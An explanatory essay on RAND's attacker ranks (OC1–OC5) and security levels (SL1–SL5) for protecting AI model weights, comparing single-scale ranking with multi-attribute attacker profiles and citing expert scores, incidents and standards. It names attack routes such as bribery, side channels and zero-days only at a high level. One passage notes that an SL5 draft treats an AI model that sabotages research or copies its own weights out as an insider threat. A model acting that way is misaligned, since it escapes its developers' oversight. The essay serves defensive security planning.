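# Can attackers be ranked well enough to set security levels for AI model weights?

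## How security levels for AI weights rank attackers

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns during training. To answer a question, the model turns the text into numbers, puts them through a long series of calculations, and turns the result back into text. The weights set how strongly each part of the calculation influences the next. They hold the product of months of training and are stored as files, so anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer.

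Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them secret and let customers use the model only over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, says these closed models are more capable on average. This makes them attractive to thieves ranging from amateurs to nation-states.

A large part of the appeal of stealing weights is that a model costs far more to train than to use. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation in the United States, cited reported training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Producing about 750 words with a finished model cost less than half a cent. To use stolen weights, a thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations, but RAND thought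 an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

A thief also escapes supervision. A developer that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can't do either with a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, observes that a model's safeguards often reside in the weights, where someone with the files can train them away. It also warns that a rival country could erase years of technological disadvantage with one successful theft.

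Few developers could protect every model as heavily as a state protects its secrets, and there would be little point in doing so for a weak model. Several have instead published policies that tie the strength of their security to the model's abilities. Governments want to be able to judge these policies because the public bears part of the risk. Developers and governments therefore need a shared way to describe how much protection is enough, and against whom. One developer's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, draws on RAND's recommendations and aims to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The word "eventually" reflects an assumption that attackers can be ranked, with states above everyone else, and that a defender can build up protection against each rank in turn.

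### Five ranks of operation

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, ranks hacking operations in five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each category describes an operation of a certain size and includes operations that are roughly comparable to it or somewhat weaker.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
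|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure and no existing access to the organisation |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad ability in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no existing access |
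| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals; or an insider with far less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major existing attack infrastructure but no existing access; or, for an insider, significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
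| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in the same range of fields, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access from decades of work; the same kinds of state resources |

The titles are only illustrations, and RAND follows the definition where the two disagree. It therefore ranks operations rather than organisations, so one organisation can appear at several ranks. A capable criminal group counts as OC3 when it spends months on a single victim and as OC2 when the victim is a low priority. Even experienced hackers count as OC1 when they attack indiscriminately across the internet. Government operations also vary in rank. RAND estimated that the leading governments can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most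 capable states care about most.

The steps between the ranks are uneven. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. OC3 and OC4 both have up to 100,000 dollars a person, but OC4 ranks higher because it has more people and more time, people from professions other than hacking, and the help of a state.

OC3 is unusual because it groups two very different attackers, a ten-person criminal team with no way into the building and a disgruntled employee with little money or skill but a working login. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although it concedes that the measures overlap only partly. For this rank, it recommends the measures against both.

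RAND still uses the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reproduces the 2024 definitions and applies them to the techniques and know-how that make AI models better, rather than to weights. It suggests that a developer might reasonably protect its weights against OC4 but its know-how only against OC2.

### Five levels of protection

For each operational capacity RAND defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, and described a benchmark system that would roughly meet it.

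- **SL1** can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1), with ordinary good practice such as access controls and a second proof of identity at login.
- **SL2** can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2), and among other things keeps the weights on servers and off employees' own machines.
- **SL3** can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3), with two independent layers of security and software that lets staff use the weights while making them hard to copy.
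- **SL4** can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4), with four independent layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.
- **SL5** could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5), with eight independent layers and storage on a completely isolated network.

The change from "likely" to "plausibly" is deliberate. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of the experts it interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker.

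Even the lower security levels make a successful attack unlikely rather than impossible. RAND's estimates of attackers' chances are for a single operation, and RAND notes that if many operations of the same rank take place, the chance that one succeeds is higher. For example, if a defence stops 98 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A developer may therefore face more risk from many weak attackers than from one strong attacker who tries once, and the developer can't learn from rank alone how many weak attackers there are.

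### What the ranking has to deliver

Five ordered categories form an ordinal scale, a ranking that shows which of two things is higher but not by how much. Marathon finishing places are also ordinal, since the runner in second place may have lost by a second or by ten minutes.

For a ranking to be useful in choosing defences, a system that stops one rank should also stop every lower rank. Otherwise, a developer that has paid for SL4 still has to worry about criminals and amateurs separately. Even a correct ranking doesn't guarantee this, because a lower-ranked attacker may have another way in. Suppose a family ranks the dogs in its street by how high they can jump, then builds a fence that the best jumper cannot clear. None of the other dogs can jump it either, but the terrier at the bottom of the list may fit under the gate.

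RAND defines its attacker categories so that each includes all the capacities of those before it. Its security levels are also cumulative, so an SL4 system has every control from SL1 to SL3. These definitions don't establish that real attackers' abilities follow the same order. RAND acknowledges that its ranking is a simplification. Attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access, and RAND combines all of these into one scale to allow a rough comparison. It asks readers to adapt their defences where the attackers they expect differ from the category.

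An attack vector is a way of getting closer to the weights. RAND lists 38, including bribery, eavesdropping, tampering with a supplier's equipment and armed break-ins, and its experts estimated how feasible each would be for each rank of attacker. Many vectors involve an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a flaw in software or hardware. The most prized exploits use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed, so even customers who install every update are exposed.

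Attackers often succeed using old, known flaws. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware, which locked victims' files until they paid, used flaws from 2010 to 2012 in attacks between 2015 and 2018, and had earned 5.9 million dollars, according to RAND. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

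### Three answers

One view is that a single scale ranks attackers well enough to set security levels. An organisation with more people and money will usually also have better tools and more patience, and a scale that both a company's board and its government can understand is worth some loss of detail. Security teams can deal with exceptions as they come up. Evidence that low-ranked attackers regularly do what the scale attributes only to high-ranked ones would weaken this view, as would evidence that exceptions are too common for the ranks to help anyone plan.

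Others would describe each attacker by a profile that lists skill, money, time, infrastructure and access separately. For example, the employee in OC3 has less money than a criminal syndicate but much closer access to the files, so neither is stronger in every respect, and a defence designed for one may not stop the other. Profiles are harder to use than ranks because five separate attributes do not give a company a single number to write into a policy. They are worth the extra effort only if attackers of equal rank need different defences.

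An attacker's route may matter more than its rank. RAND warns that in most cases a single vulnerable vector can be enough to compromise an organisation, and that spending on defences against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about the theft of AI know-how, the experts judged several vectors feasible for every rank, including OC1. These included exposed login details and faulty configurations, which succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. Know-how leaks more easily than terabytes of weights, so the finding may not fully apply to weights. But if most thefts depend on such openings, a developer would learn more from mapping who holds passwords and copies of the weights than from ranking attackers.

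The answers are partly compatible, because a single scale could work well for setting a security budget but badly for deciding which routes of attack to block.

### What there is to go on

There is no long record of stolen weights against which to test the three answers. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had written the year before that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably, perhaps twice, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two statements are consistent if leaks don't count as thefts, and Bengio and colleagues do mention leaks and thefts separately as ways closed weights can get out.

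A later case comes closer. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that a well-known criminal group seeking money had taken billing records and confidential login keys. On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines, and the next day an intruder used the provider to reach those machines. In its first public notice, the company reported no sign of access to model data. But in its notice of 9 November, it reported that the intruders had reached incomplete model weights belonging to a small number of customers, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, an article from the Chinese news site DoNews.

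So criminals have gained access to model weights, partly through a supplier. The case falls short of the kind of theft the security levels mainly address, because the weights were incomplete and belonged to a hosting company's customers, with no sign that they included a leading developer's closed model. It is also unclear whether the intruders wanted the weights, since the attack fitted a pattern in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill.

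Companies can also imitate a model without taking its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA warned in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. The firms used distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors because its study covers mimicry as well as copying, but the imitator ends up with different weights.

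Most of the evidence therefore comes from attacks on other targets, such as government agencies, software makers, banks and hospitals. A break-in at a software company is good evidence of who can get inside a well-defended network, but weaker evidence of who could then carry off terabytes of data unnoticed. RAND regards the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender. The record is also incomplete for the most capable attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

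Any claim that states can do something criminals cannot depends on correctly attributing past attacks to one or the other. If investigators named a state partly because the attack looked too sophisticated for criminals, that case cannot also be used as proof that criminals are incapable of it.

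## The case for a single scale

RAND accepts the simplification of a single scale because AI developers and governments want to raise security in steps as models become more capable. This requires an order for both the steps and the attackers that each step should stop.

### Why attackers might fit on one scale

The five categories mark thresholds on a continuum rather than separate kinds of attacker, so the scale can still be used when a real operation falls between two of them. An operation with 40 people and three million dollars exceeds the description of OC3 but fits within that of OC4. A defender would treat it as OC4 and have some margin.

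Clothes shops also use a single scale. People differ in height, chest and arm length, but shirts come in small, medium and large. The sizes work because people with broad chests usually have longer arms too, and because no shop could stock a shirt for every combination.

Attackers' strengths also tend to go together, partly because an attacker with money can buy many of the others. RAND reports market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. At the top price, an OC3 operation could not afford one with its million dollars, while an OC4 operation could afford four and an OC5 operation could afford 400.

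These quantities matter because a defence that works against a few unknown flaws, or zero-days, may fail against many. Monitoring software and a second layer of security can stop an intruder who has two zero-days, but an intruder with 50 can break the monitoring software and then each layer in turn. Capable states may not need to buy zero-days. China, for example, requires companies and researchers to report newly found flaws to the government.

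States also spread their costs over many operations. RAND points out that a state that already has the tools for an attack pays far less for each further use, so an outsider who counts the full cost of developing them might overestimate what the attack costs the state. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which gives an idea of how often a large state can reuse its tools.

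Access fits this pattern less well, as the poorly funded employee in OC3 shows.

### How experts scored each attack

A ranking of attackers is of little use to a defender who doesn't know what attackers at each rank can do. RAND therefore put its 38 attack vectors in a table and scored each of the five attacker categories from 1 to 5 on every vector.

The paper first chose the attack vectors, looking for public evidence that someone had used each one successfully against a real system. Without such evidence, it kept a vector if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several reported cases that had never become public.

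RAND consulted 32 experts to produce the scores. Six were information security specialists in government national security roles, six were prominent in the security industry, and 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts gave initial estimates, commented on the tentative scores RAND derived from them, and then debated the results at in-person workshops.

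Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong. This was a sensible use of their time, but a score that nobody challenged may reflect the views of only a few people. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND overruled an expert only when the evidence directly contradicted the claim, for example if someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out several times.

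Each score stands for a range of probabilities:

| Score | Chance that a single operation succeeds with the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20 percent |
| 2 | 20 to 40 percent |
| 3 | 40 to 60 percent |
| 4 | 60 to 80 percent |
| 5 | More than 80 percent |

The imagined victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. If an attack consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has that defence.

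Against this victim, amateurs score 3 on social engineering (tricking staff into helping), which means a 40 to 60 percent chance of success. That score is compatible with SL1's purpose of stopping amateurs, because an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. If a theft takes three steps, each with an independent 50 percent chance, it succeeds only one time in eight (0.5³ = 12.5 percent).

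The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk. Military takeover of a data centre scores 1 for OC4, even though that category covers operations with a state's resources. Many states have soldiers who could seize a building, so the low score probably reflects unwillingness more than inability. A defender planning for peacetime may want the scores to include willingness, but a state's restraint could disappear quickly in a crisis.

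Each category contains many kinds of attacker, and for each attack RAND scored the member most capable of it. The scores for OC3 may therefore describe a syndicate in one row and an employee in another, and there may be no single attacker that fits them all. A note under the printed table in *Securing AI Model Weights* instead describes the scores as the chance that an arbitrary member of the category could carry out the attack, which would usually be lower. The most capable member is the safer basis for choosing defences, because a more capable syndicate will eventually attack a system that can stop only the average one.

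### From a score to a defence

RAND used the scores to assign each defence to a security level. A defence against a particular attack vector is first required at the lowest level whose matching category of attackers scores above 1, which means those attackers have more than about a 20 percent chance of success.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences begin at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
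| Using exposed login details | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Bribing staff or gaining their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |

Employees can expose login details by leaving passwords on sticky notes or in published code. Even an amateur has a 40 to 60 percent chance of exploiting them, so the defences start at SL1, with two-factor authentication and password rules.

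Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, and 4 for OC3 attackers. A company at SL2 therefore has little specific protection against a corrupt employee, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds a programme for detecting insider threats and requires more than one person to approve sensitive uses of the weights.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns secrets from signals that a machine gives off by accident, such as radio emissions or small differences in its response time. This type of attack first scores above 1 at OC4, so SL4 requires protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that use stray emissions. At OC5 the score rises to 3, and SL5 adds deliberate noise and time delays to hide the signals. The rule determines only the level at which defences begin, and they can become stronger at later levels.

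RAND relied a good deal on judgement as well as the scores to set the security levels, and did not follow the rule mechanically. For example, planting a portable device, such as a doctored USB cable, already scores 2 for amateurs, but routine sweeps for unauthorised devices first appear at SL3. Experts also considered how measures work together and how many layers a system needs.

### What the scores show

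If a score of 2 or more means that an attack is within reach, the number of attacks within reach rises at every rank:

| Category | Attack vectors within reach, out of 38 | Added at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 10 |
| OC2 | 15 | 5 |
| OC3 | 29 | 14 |
| OC4 | 37 | 8 |
| OC5 | 38 | 1 |

Each category scores at least as high as the one below it on all 38 attacks, and higher on several. This pattern is called dominance. If real attackers followed it, a single scale would lose little information that matters for defence, because a company ready for everything OC4 can do would also be ready for everything OC3 can do.

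However, the pattern comes partly from the method. RAND had defined each category to include the capacities of the ones before it, so an expert who accepted the definitions had no reason to give a higher category a lower score. The experts could fill in the table without obvious contradictions, but their scores aren't independent evidence that attackers fall into this order.

The largest change comes at OC3, which adds 14 attacks. Criminal syndicates and insiders can attempt 29 in total, about three-quarters of the list. OC3 ties with OC4 on 14 rows, including social engineering, bribery, extortion and direct physical access to sensitive systems. The 14 also include military takeover, on which both score 1.

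OC4 is ahead on the other 24 rows, usually by a single point. It leads by two points on six:

- having a large supply of zero-days
- finding less secure copies of the data
- eavesdropping
- getting past physical access controls
- placing an agent in a job at the company
- gaining leverage over the organisation itself

The list supports the idea that state operations have some distinct advantages. It also suggests that the distinction between OC3 and OC4 matters much more for some attacks than for others, which a single rank can't show.

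For a developer deciding whether to move from SL3 to SL4, the most useful rows may be those where everyone below OC4 scores 1. RAND counts eight and remarks that many companies may not have them on their radar. The printed scores in *Securing AI Model Weights* give nine:

- deliberate backdoors in access control products
- model extraction, or working out the weights from a model's answers
- side-channel attacks
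- evading physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- armed break-ins
- placing an agent in a job
- gaining leverage over the organisation
- military takeover

Military takeover scores above 1 only at OC5, and the count without it is eight. The summary of the same work gives a count of about a dozen attacks that are feasible only for states. The exact count matters less than the meaning of a score of 1, which covers any chance of success up to 20 percent. A criminal group could therefore still succeed with one of these attacks occasionally.

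### Why insiders and syndicates share a rank

A syndicate and a disgruntled employee share OC3 only because stopping either takes a similar investment. Some of the measures needed to stop them differ, so RAND includes in SL3 every measure that is necessary against at least one of them.

A company can avoid deciding which attacker is stronger by combining the measures that stop each one. If one set of measures stops syndicates and another stops insiders, installing both sets stops both attackers, as long as the measures don't interfere with one another. A company that worries about only one of these attackers will spend more than it needs to.

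Defending against insiders as well as outsiders may require less extra spending than it seems to, because many measures work against both. An outsider who takes over an employee's laptop can do much of what the employee could do. If a company lets only a few people use the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult, it protects itself against both a dishonest researcher and a criminal with a researcher's password.

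The same reasoning supports RAND's scale as a whole, because each security level includes the measures from the levels below it. Once a lab has blocked a method that a lower-ranked attacker is unusually good at, it can add defences against higher-ranked attackers while keeping that protection. The scale can therefore be a good guide to defence even if real attackers don't fit a single ranking, provided that each measure is required from the level at which an attacker could first exploit its absence.

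This condition is demanding. If criminals can carry out an attack that the table scores as 1 for OC3, the specific defence against it may not be included until SL4, and a company that stops at SL3 will go without it. The scores for the lower ranks therefore matter a great deal, and it is somewhat reassuring that RAND's experts agreed more closely about them than about OC4 and OC5. But experts can agree and still be wrong or out of date. RAND marked seven of the 38 rows as attacks whose nature could change very quickly, including social engineering, password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI.

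### What fixed levels offer

Many security frameworks don't use levels of this kind. The *Cybersecurity Framework* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, leaves each organisation to set its own requirements. This flexibility is often an advantage, because organisations such as hospitals and shipping companies have different systems and face different attackers.

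RAND argues that defining attackers for themselves suits AI developers less well than other companies. Without a common reference, organisations can reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker. This is tolerable when a company will bear most of the loss from its own mistake. When the public shares the risk, a government official needs to check the company's security plan, and can't easily do so if the company uses its own definitions.

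Fixed levels let outsiders check a developer's security commitments. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal by Nevo, the lead researcher on the 2024 RAND study, notes that one developer's commitment to SL2 would stop professional opportunists but not syndicates or insiders. Someone who has never seen the company's network can understand that gap and ask about it.

A scale also helps a company decide what to spend on first. RAND generally recommends putting mature versions of one level's measures in place before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. A company would gain little from shielding a server room against stray radio signals while its staff still share passwords. However, a company with a short deadline may have to start early on measures that take years, such as new hardware.

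A profile alone wouldn't produce this order, because the company would still have to decide whether to defend first against an attacker with money or one with access.

Fixed levels can also help when experts disagree. RAND's experts were divided over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. They agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which of those measures contribute most to security. A company can adopt all of a level's measures without waiting for the experts to rank them.

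A company may follow the list and neglect a weakness specific to its own systems. RAND acknowledges this risk and presents its benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a test of compliance.

### How others have used the scale

RAND's later work is one test of whether the scale is useful beyond its original purpose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same attacker categories to build a new set of five security levels for AI know-how. Of the 44 attack vectors they list, 38 come from the earlier framework. The six new ones include drawing information out of employees in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Either method could reveal a valuable idea but would be of little use for stealing terabytes of weights.

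The change of target altered the defences much more than it altered the description of the attackers. For instance, separating teams so that few people know a complete secret became the central principle, because securing a server room doesn't protect what researchers remember. The same five categories could still organise both problems, which is a point in favour of the scale.

The 2026 study, however, used a different scoring method from the 2024 table. Twenty experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, gave yes-or-no judgements on whether each attack was feasible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then combined the answers into a five-point scale. If 14 of the 20 experts answer yes, this suggests that most of them think the attack can work, not that it has a 70 percent chance of working. A 4 in the 2026 study is therefore not directly comparable with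 a 4 in the 2024 table.

The researchers also compared how capable experts thought the attackers were with how effective they thought the defences were, and used the gaps to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. This is a useful check on whether the defences suit the attacker categories, but it takes the categories themselves as given.

Others have begun to turn the top of the scale into detailed requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical work involves about 100 people from AI developers, government and data centre companies. They take the term SL5 from RAND and restate RAND's description of OC5 as their main threat. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

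The draft illustrates how agreeing on which attacker to stop lets engineers at different companies work on the same requirement. It builds on a NIST catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control, for instance, calls for hardware to keep parts of a system separate, without naming the parts. Thiergart and colleagues fill in the blank with the AI chip and the computer that hosts it, so that an intruder who controls the host still can't read the weights from the chip's memory.

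The two projects show that specialists find the scale practical enough to build on. They do not show that attackers form a single order. Both adopted the categories without testing them against a record of past attacks, and two of the researchers on the 2024 study also worked on its 2026 successor.

The SL5 draft also extends the scale to an attacker outside RAND's five categories, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a distinct form of insider threat. They include no measures specifically for it in the first version because, they argue, the defences overlap substantially with those against states.

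## The case for describing attackers by several attributes

Insiders, whether human or AI, are the hardest attackers to place on a single scale, because their access can be far better than their other resources. A profile of several attributes lets a defender record access separately instead of averaging it with the rest.

### When neither attacker is stronger

An individual attacker dominates another if it is at least as strong on every attribute and stronger on at least one. Two attackers are incomparable if each is stronger than the other on some attribute. Flats can be compared in the same way. Every buyer should prefer a flat that is larger and cheaper than an otherwise identical one, but if one is larger and the other is cheaper, the better choice depends on the buyer.

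The criminal team and the insider are both in OC3, but they cannot be ranked against each other. *Securing AI Model Weights* gives a senior member of the developer's research team as an example of the insider.

| Attribute | Criminal team | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ten | One |
| Hacking expertise | Experienced professionals | Much less |
| Money | Up to $1 million | Much less |
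| Attack infrastructure | Major, already in place | Much less |
| Access to the developer | None at the start | Significant access to sensitive resources |

The team is ahead on four of the five rows, but that doesn't show which attacker is more dangerous. The team may spend months trying to reach a system that the researcher logs in to every morning. If the developer guards that system well against outsiders but lets senior staff copy files from it, the researcher is the greater threat. The team may be the greater threat if copying is difficult but the software is full of old flaws.

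RAND scored each attack for whichever OC3 member is better at it, so the OC3 column may mix scores for the two attackers. The score of 4 for finding and exploiting a single zero-day probably describes the criminal team, and the score of 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems probably describes the employee.

The mixture does little harm when a developer is choosing which attacks to defend against, but it can mislead anyone estimating whether one attacker could complete a theft that takes several steps. Suppose a theft requires both a zero-day and physical access. The team has a 70 percent chance of managing the first and a 10 percent chance of the second, while the employee's chances are 10 and 50 percent. If the steps are independent, the team succeeds 7 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.1) and the employee 5 percent (0.1 × 0.5). Multiplying the two figures in the column gives 35 percent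 (0.7 × 0.5), which would apply only if the team and the employee worked together.

Attackers at different ranks can also be incomparable. RAND stipulates that OC4 includes all the capacities of OC3, but its description of an OC4 operation lists people, money, infrastructure and state resources, with no existing access to the developer. The senior researcher therefore starts with access that a 100-person state operation may lack. The state has a good chance of gaining that access, since OC4 scores 4 for bribing staff and 3 for placing an agent in a job. But these scores represent probabilities of success, and a new recruit may need months or years to reach a senior position.

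### How often one attacker dominates another

A short calculation shows why the number of attributes matters. Suppose attackers differ on *k* attributes, the attributes are independent of one another, and no two attackers ever tie. Pick two attackers at random and call them A and B. On any single attribute, A is stronger with probability ½. A is therefore stronger on all *k* attributes with probability (½)ᵏ, and the same goes for B. The chance that one of them dominates the other is the sum:

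2 × (½)ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ

If attackers' strengths on different attributes were unrelated, the share of pairs in which one attacker is stronger on every attribute would be 100 percent with one attribute, 50 percent with two, about 6 percent with five and about 3 percent with six. A single scale would then be close to useless, because almost every ranking would depend on how someone had chosen to weigh the attributes.

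At the other extreme, the attributes might be perfectly correlated. The richer of two attackers would then always be more skilled, more patient and better connected. A company could rank any two attackers by measuring only the attribute that was easiest to observe.

Whether one scale works therefore depends on how strongly the attributes are correlated. A correlation of 0 means two attributes have no tendency to move together, and a correlation of 1 means they move in step. The table gives the share of random pairs of attackers in which one dominates the other, assuming that each attribute follows a bell curve and that every two attributes have the same correlation.

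| Correlation between attributes | Two attributes | Six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 68% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Even at 0.9, which would be a very strong relationship, about a third of pairs have no clear order when there are six attributes.

These percentages probably overstate the problem, because the calculation counts small reversals the same as large ones. If a state agency is far ahead of an amateur on five attributes and slightly behind on the sixth, the two are technically incomparable, but any defender would consider the agency the greater threat.

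However, the correlation also depends on which attackers are in the sample. Across a whole primary school, taller children read better because they are older, but height barely predicts reading ability within a single class. Similarly, skill, money and infrastructure may be closely related across the range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies, yet only loosely related among attackers near the boundary between OC3 and OC4. A developer choosing between SL3 and SL4 needs the scale to work at that boundary.

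### Strengths that money can't reliably buy

Attributes are most likely to be strongly correlated when an attacker can buy them. Money pays for staff, computers, exploits and rented servers, and some useful tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. If a profile contained only things that money can buy, the attacker's budget could replace it, and a single scale would be enough to rank attackers.

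Money can also buy access, but less reliably. Bribery scores 4 for OC3, which suggests that a well-funded criminal group can often find someone to bribe. But the group gets only the access that person has, and an employee who refuses may report the offer. A dishonest senior researcher already has access and doesn't need to find someone to bribe.

Legal power is even harder to buy. A government can intercept communications legally under its own law, and it can order companies on its territory to hand over data. A criminal with $10 million can't buy that authority, except perhaps by corrupting an official who holds it.

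This power also depends on where the victim is. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder in countries where the intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. The same agency could therefore be much stronger against a developer in its own country than against one abroad. A single rank for the agency would hide this difference, and so would a profile that left out the target's location.

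Attackers with more money may be less willing to take risks. An agency that fears a diplomatic crisis has more to lose from exposure than an angry employee who has already decided to leave. RAND's scores combine willingness with ability, and a profile could separate the two. If a profile had only two attributes and they always moved in opposite directions, no pair of attackers could be ranked. The table above doesn't include negative correlations, so if richer attackers are more cautious, fewer pairs can be ranked than it implies.

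### STIX and its separate fields

Security analysts already record several attributes of attackers separately. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format that companies and governments use to exchange information about attacks. In the version published by OASIS Open (2025), the non-profit body behind the standard, analysts can fill in separate fields for an attacker's type, role, sophistication and resources. RAND cites an earlier version for descriptions of some of the attributes that its own scale combines.

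The type field offers 13 labels, including nation-state, crime syndicate, disgruntled insider and unknown, and one attacker can have several. The role field covers what the attacker does in an operation, such as writing malicious software, running the servers or paying for the work. Sophistication has seven levels:

- **None:** runs tools without understanding them and can't launch a targeted attack.
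- **Minimal:** uses well-known scripts that others wrote.
- **Intermediate:** uses existing toolkits proficiently and plans its own attacks.
- **Advanced:** builds its own tools to exploit publicly known flaws.
- **Expert:** also attacks unknown flaws and creates tools from scratch.
- **Innovator:** works in a well-funded team that discovers flaws and invents new techniques.
- **Strategic:** a state actor that can tamper with products during design, manufacture or supply.

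OASIS Open treats skill and resources as separate attributes because a brilliant attacker may have very little money, while an unskilled one may have the backing of an organised crime ring. It also notes that employees who act as spies can be as effective and damaging as professional intelligence organisations, even when they are mostly opportunistic.

The levels at the top of the list do not separate skill from money or identity. An innovator is "well-funded" by definition, and a strategic attacker is a state by definition. An analyst who used these labels to test whether skill and resources go together would find a strong correlation partly because of the wording. A brilliant attacker who worked alone and discovered new flaws without funding would fit "expert" better than "innovator", however good the work was.

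Also, STIX was made for analysts to label attackers they have observed or suspect, whereas an AI developer has to plan for attackers who may never have tried to steal weights.

### Zhang's six attributes

A more recent scheme, from Zhang's (2026) *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes possible attackers by six attributes, with 29 tiers in total. The work is a master's capstone at Tsinghua University on judging how people might misuse open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker they have in mind before they test a model, so that others can interpret and compare the results.

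The scheme draws partly on RAND's categories but doesn't combine the attributes into a rank. Zhang illustrates the scheme with a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone and a five-person criminal group that hacks for money.

| Attribute | Lone researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI models | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Prior knowledge of the field | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
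| Organisational capacity | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Operational infrastructure | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Financial capacity | 1 of 5 (under $1,000) | 3 of 5 ($50,000 to $1 million) |
| Time horizon | 4 of 5 (one to six months) | 2 of 5 (one day to a week) |

Neither attacker is ahead on every attribute. The group is ahead on four, and the researcher is ahead on knowledge and time. The comparison is a little artificial, since the researcher knows biology and the group knows hacking, but Zhang's practical point doesn't depend on it. Someone who called both attackers "moderately capable" would test a model the same way for both. But the researcher already knows the science and might want help with planning, while the group might want the model to fill gaps in its knowledge of the target.

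Developers' published policies often contain such labels. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found phrases such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced" with no further definition. One policy was far more specific about a hacker its developer worried about, giving a level of education, three months of work and $1 million for computing.

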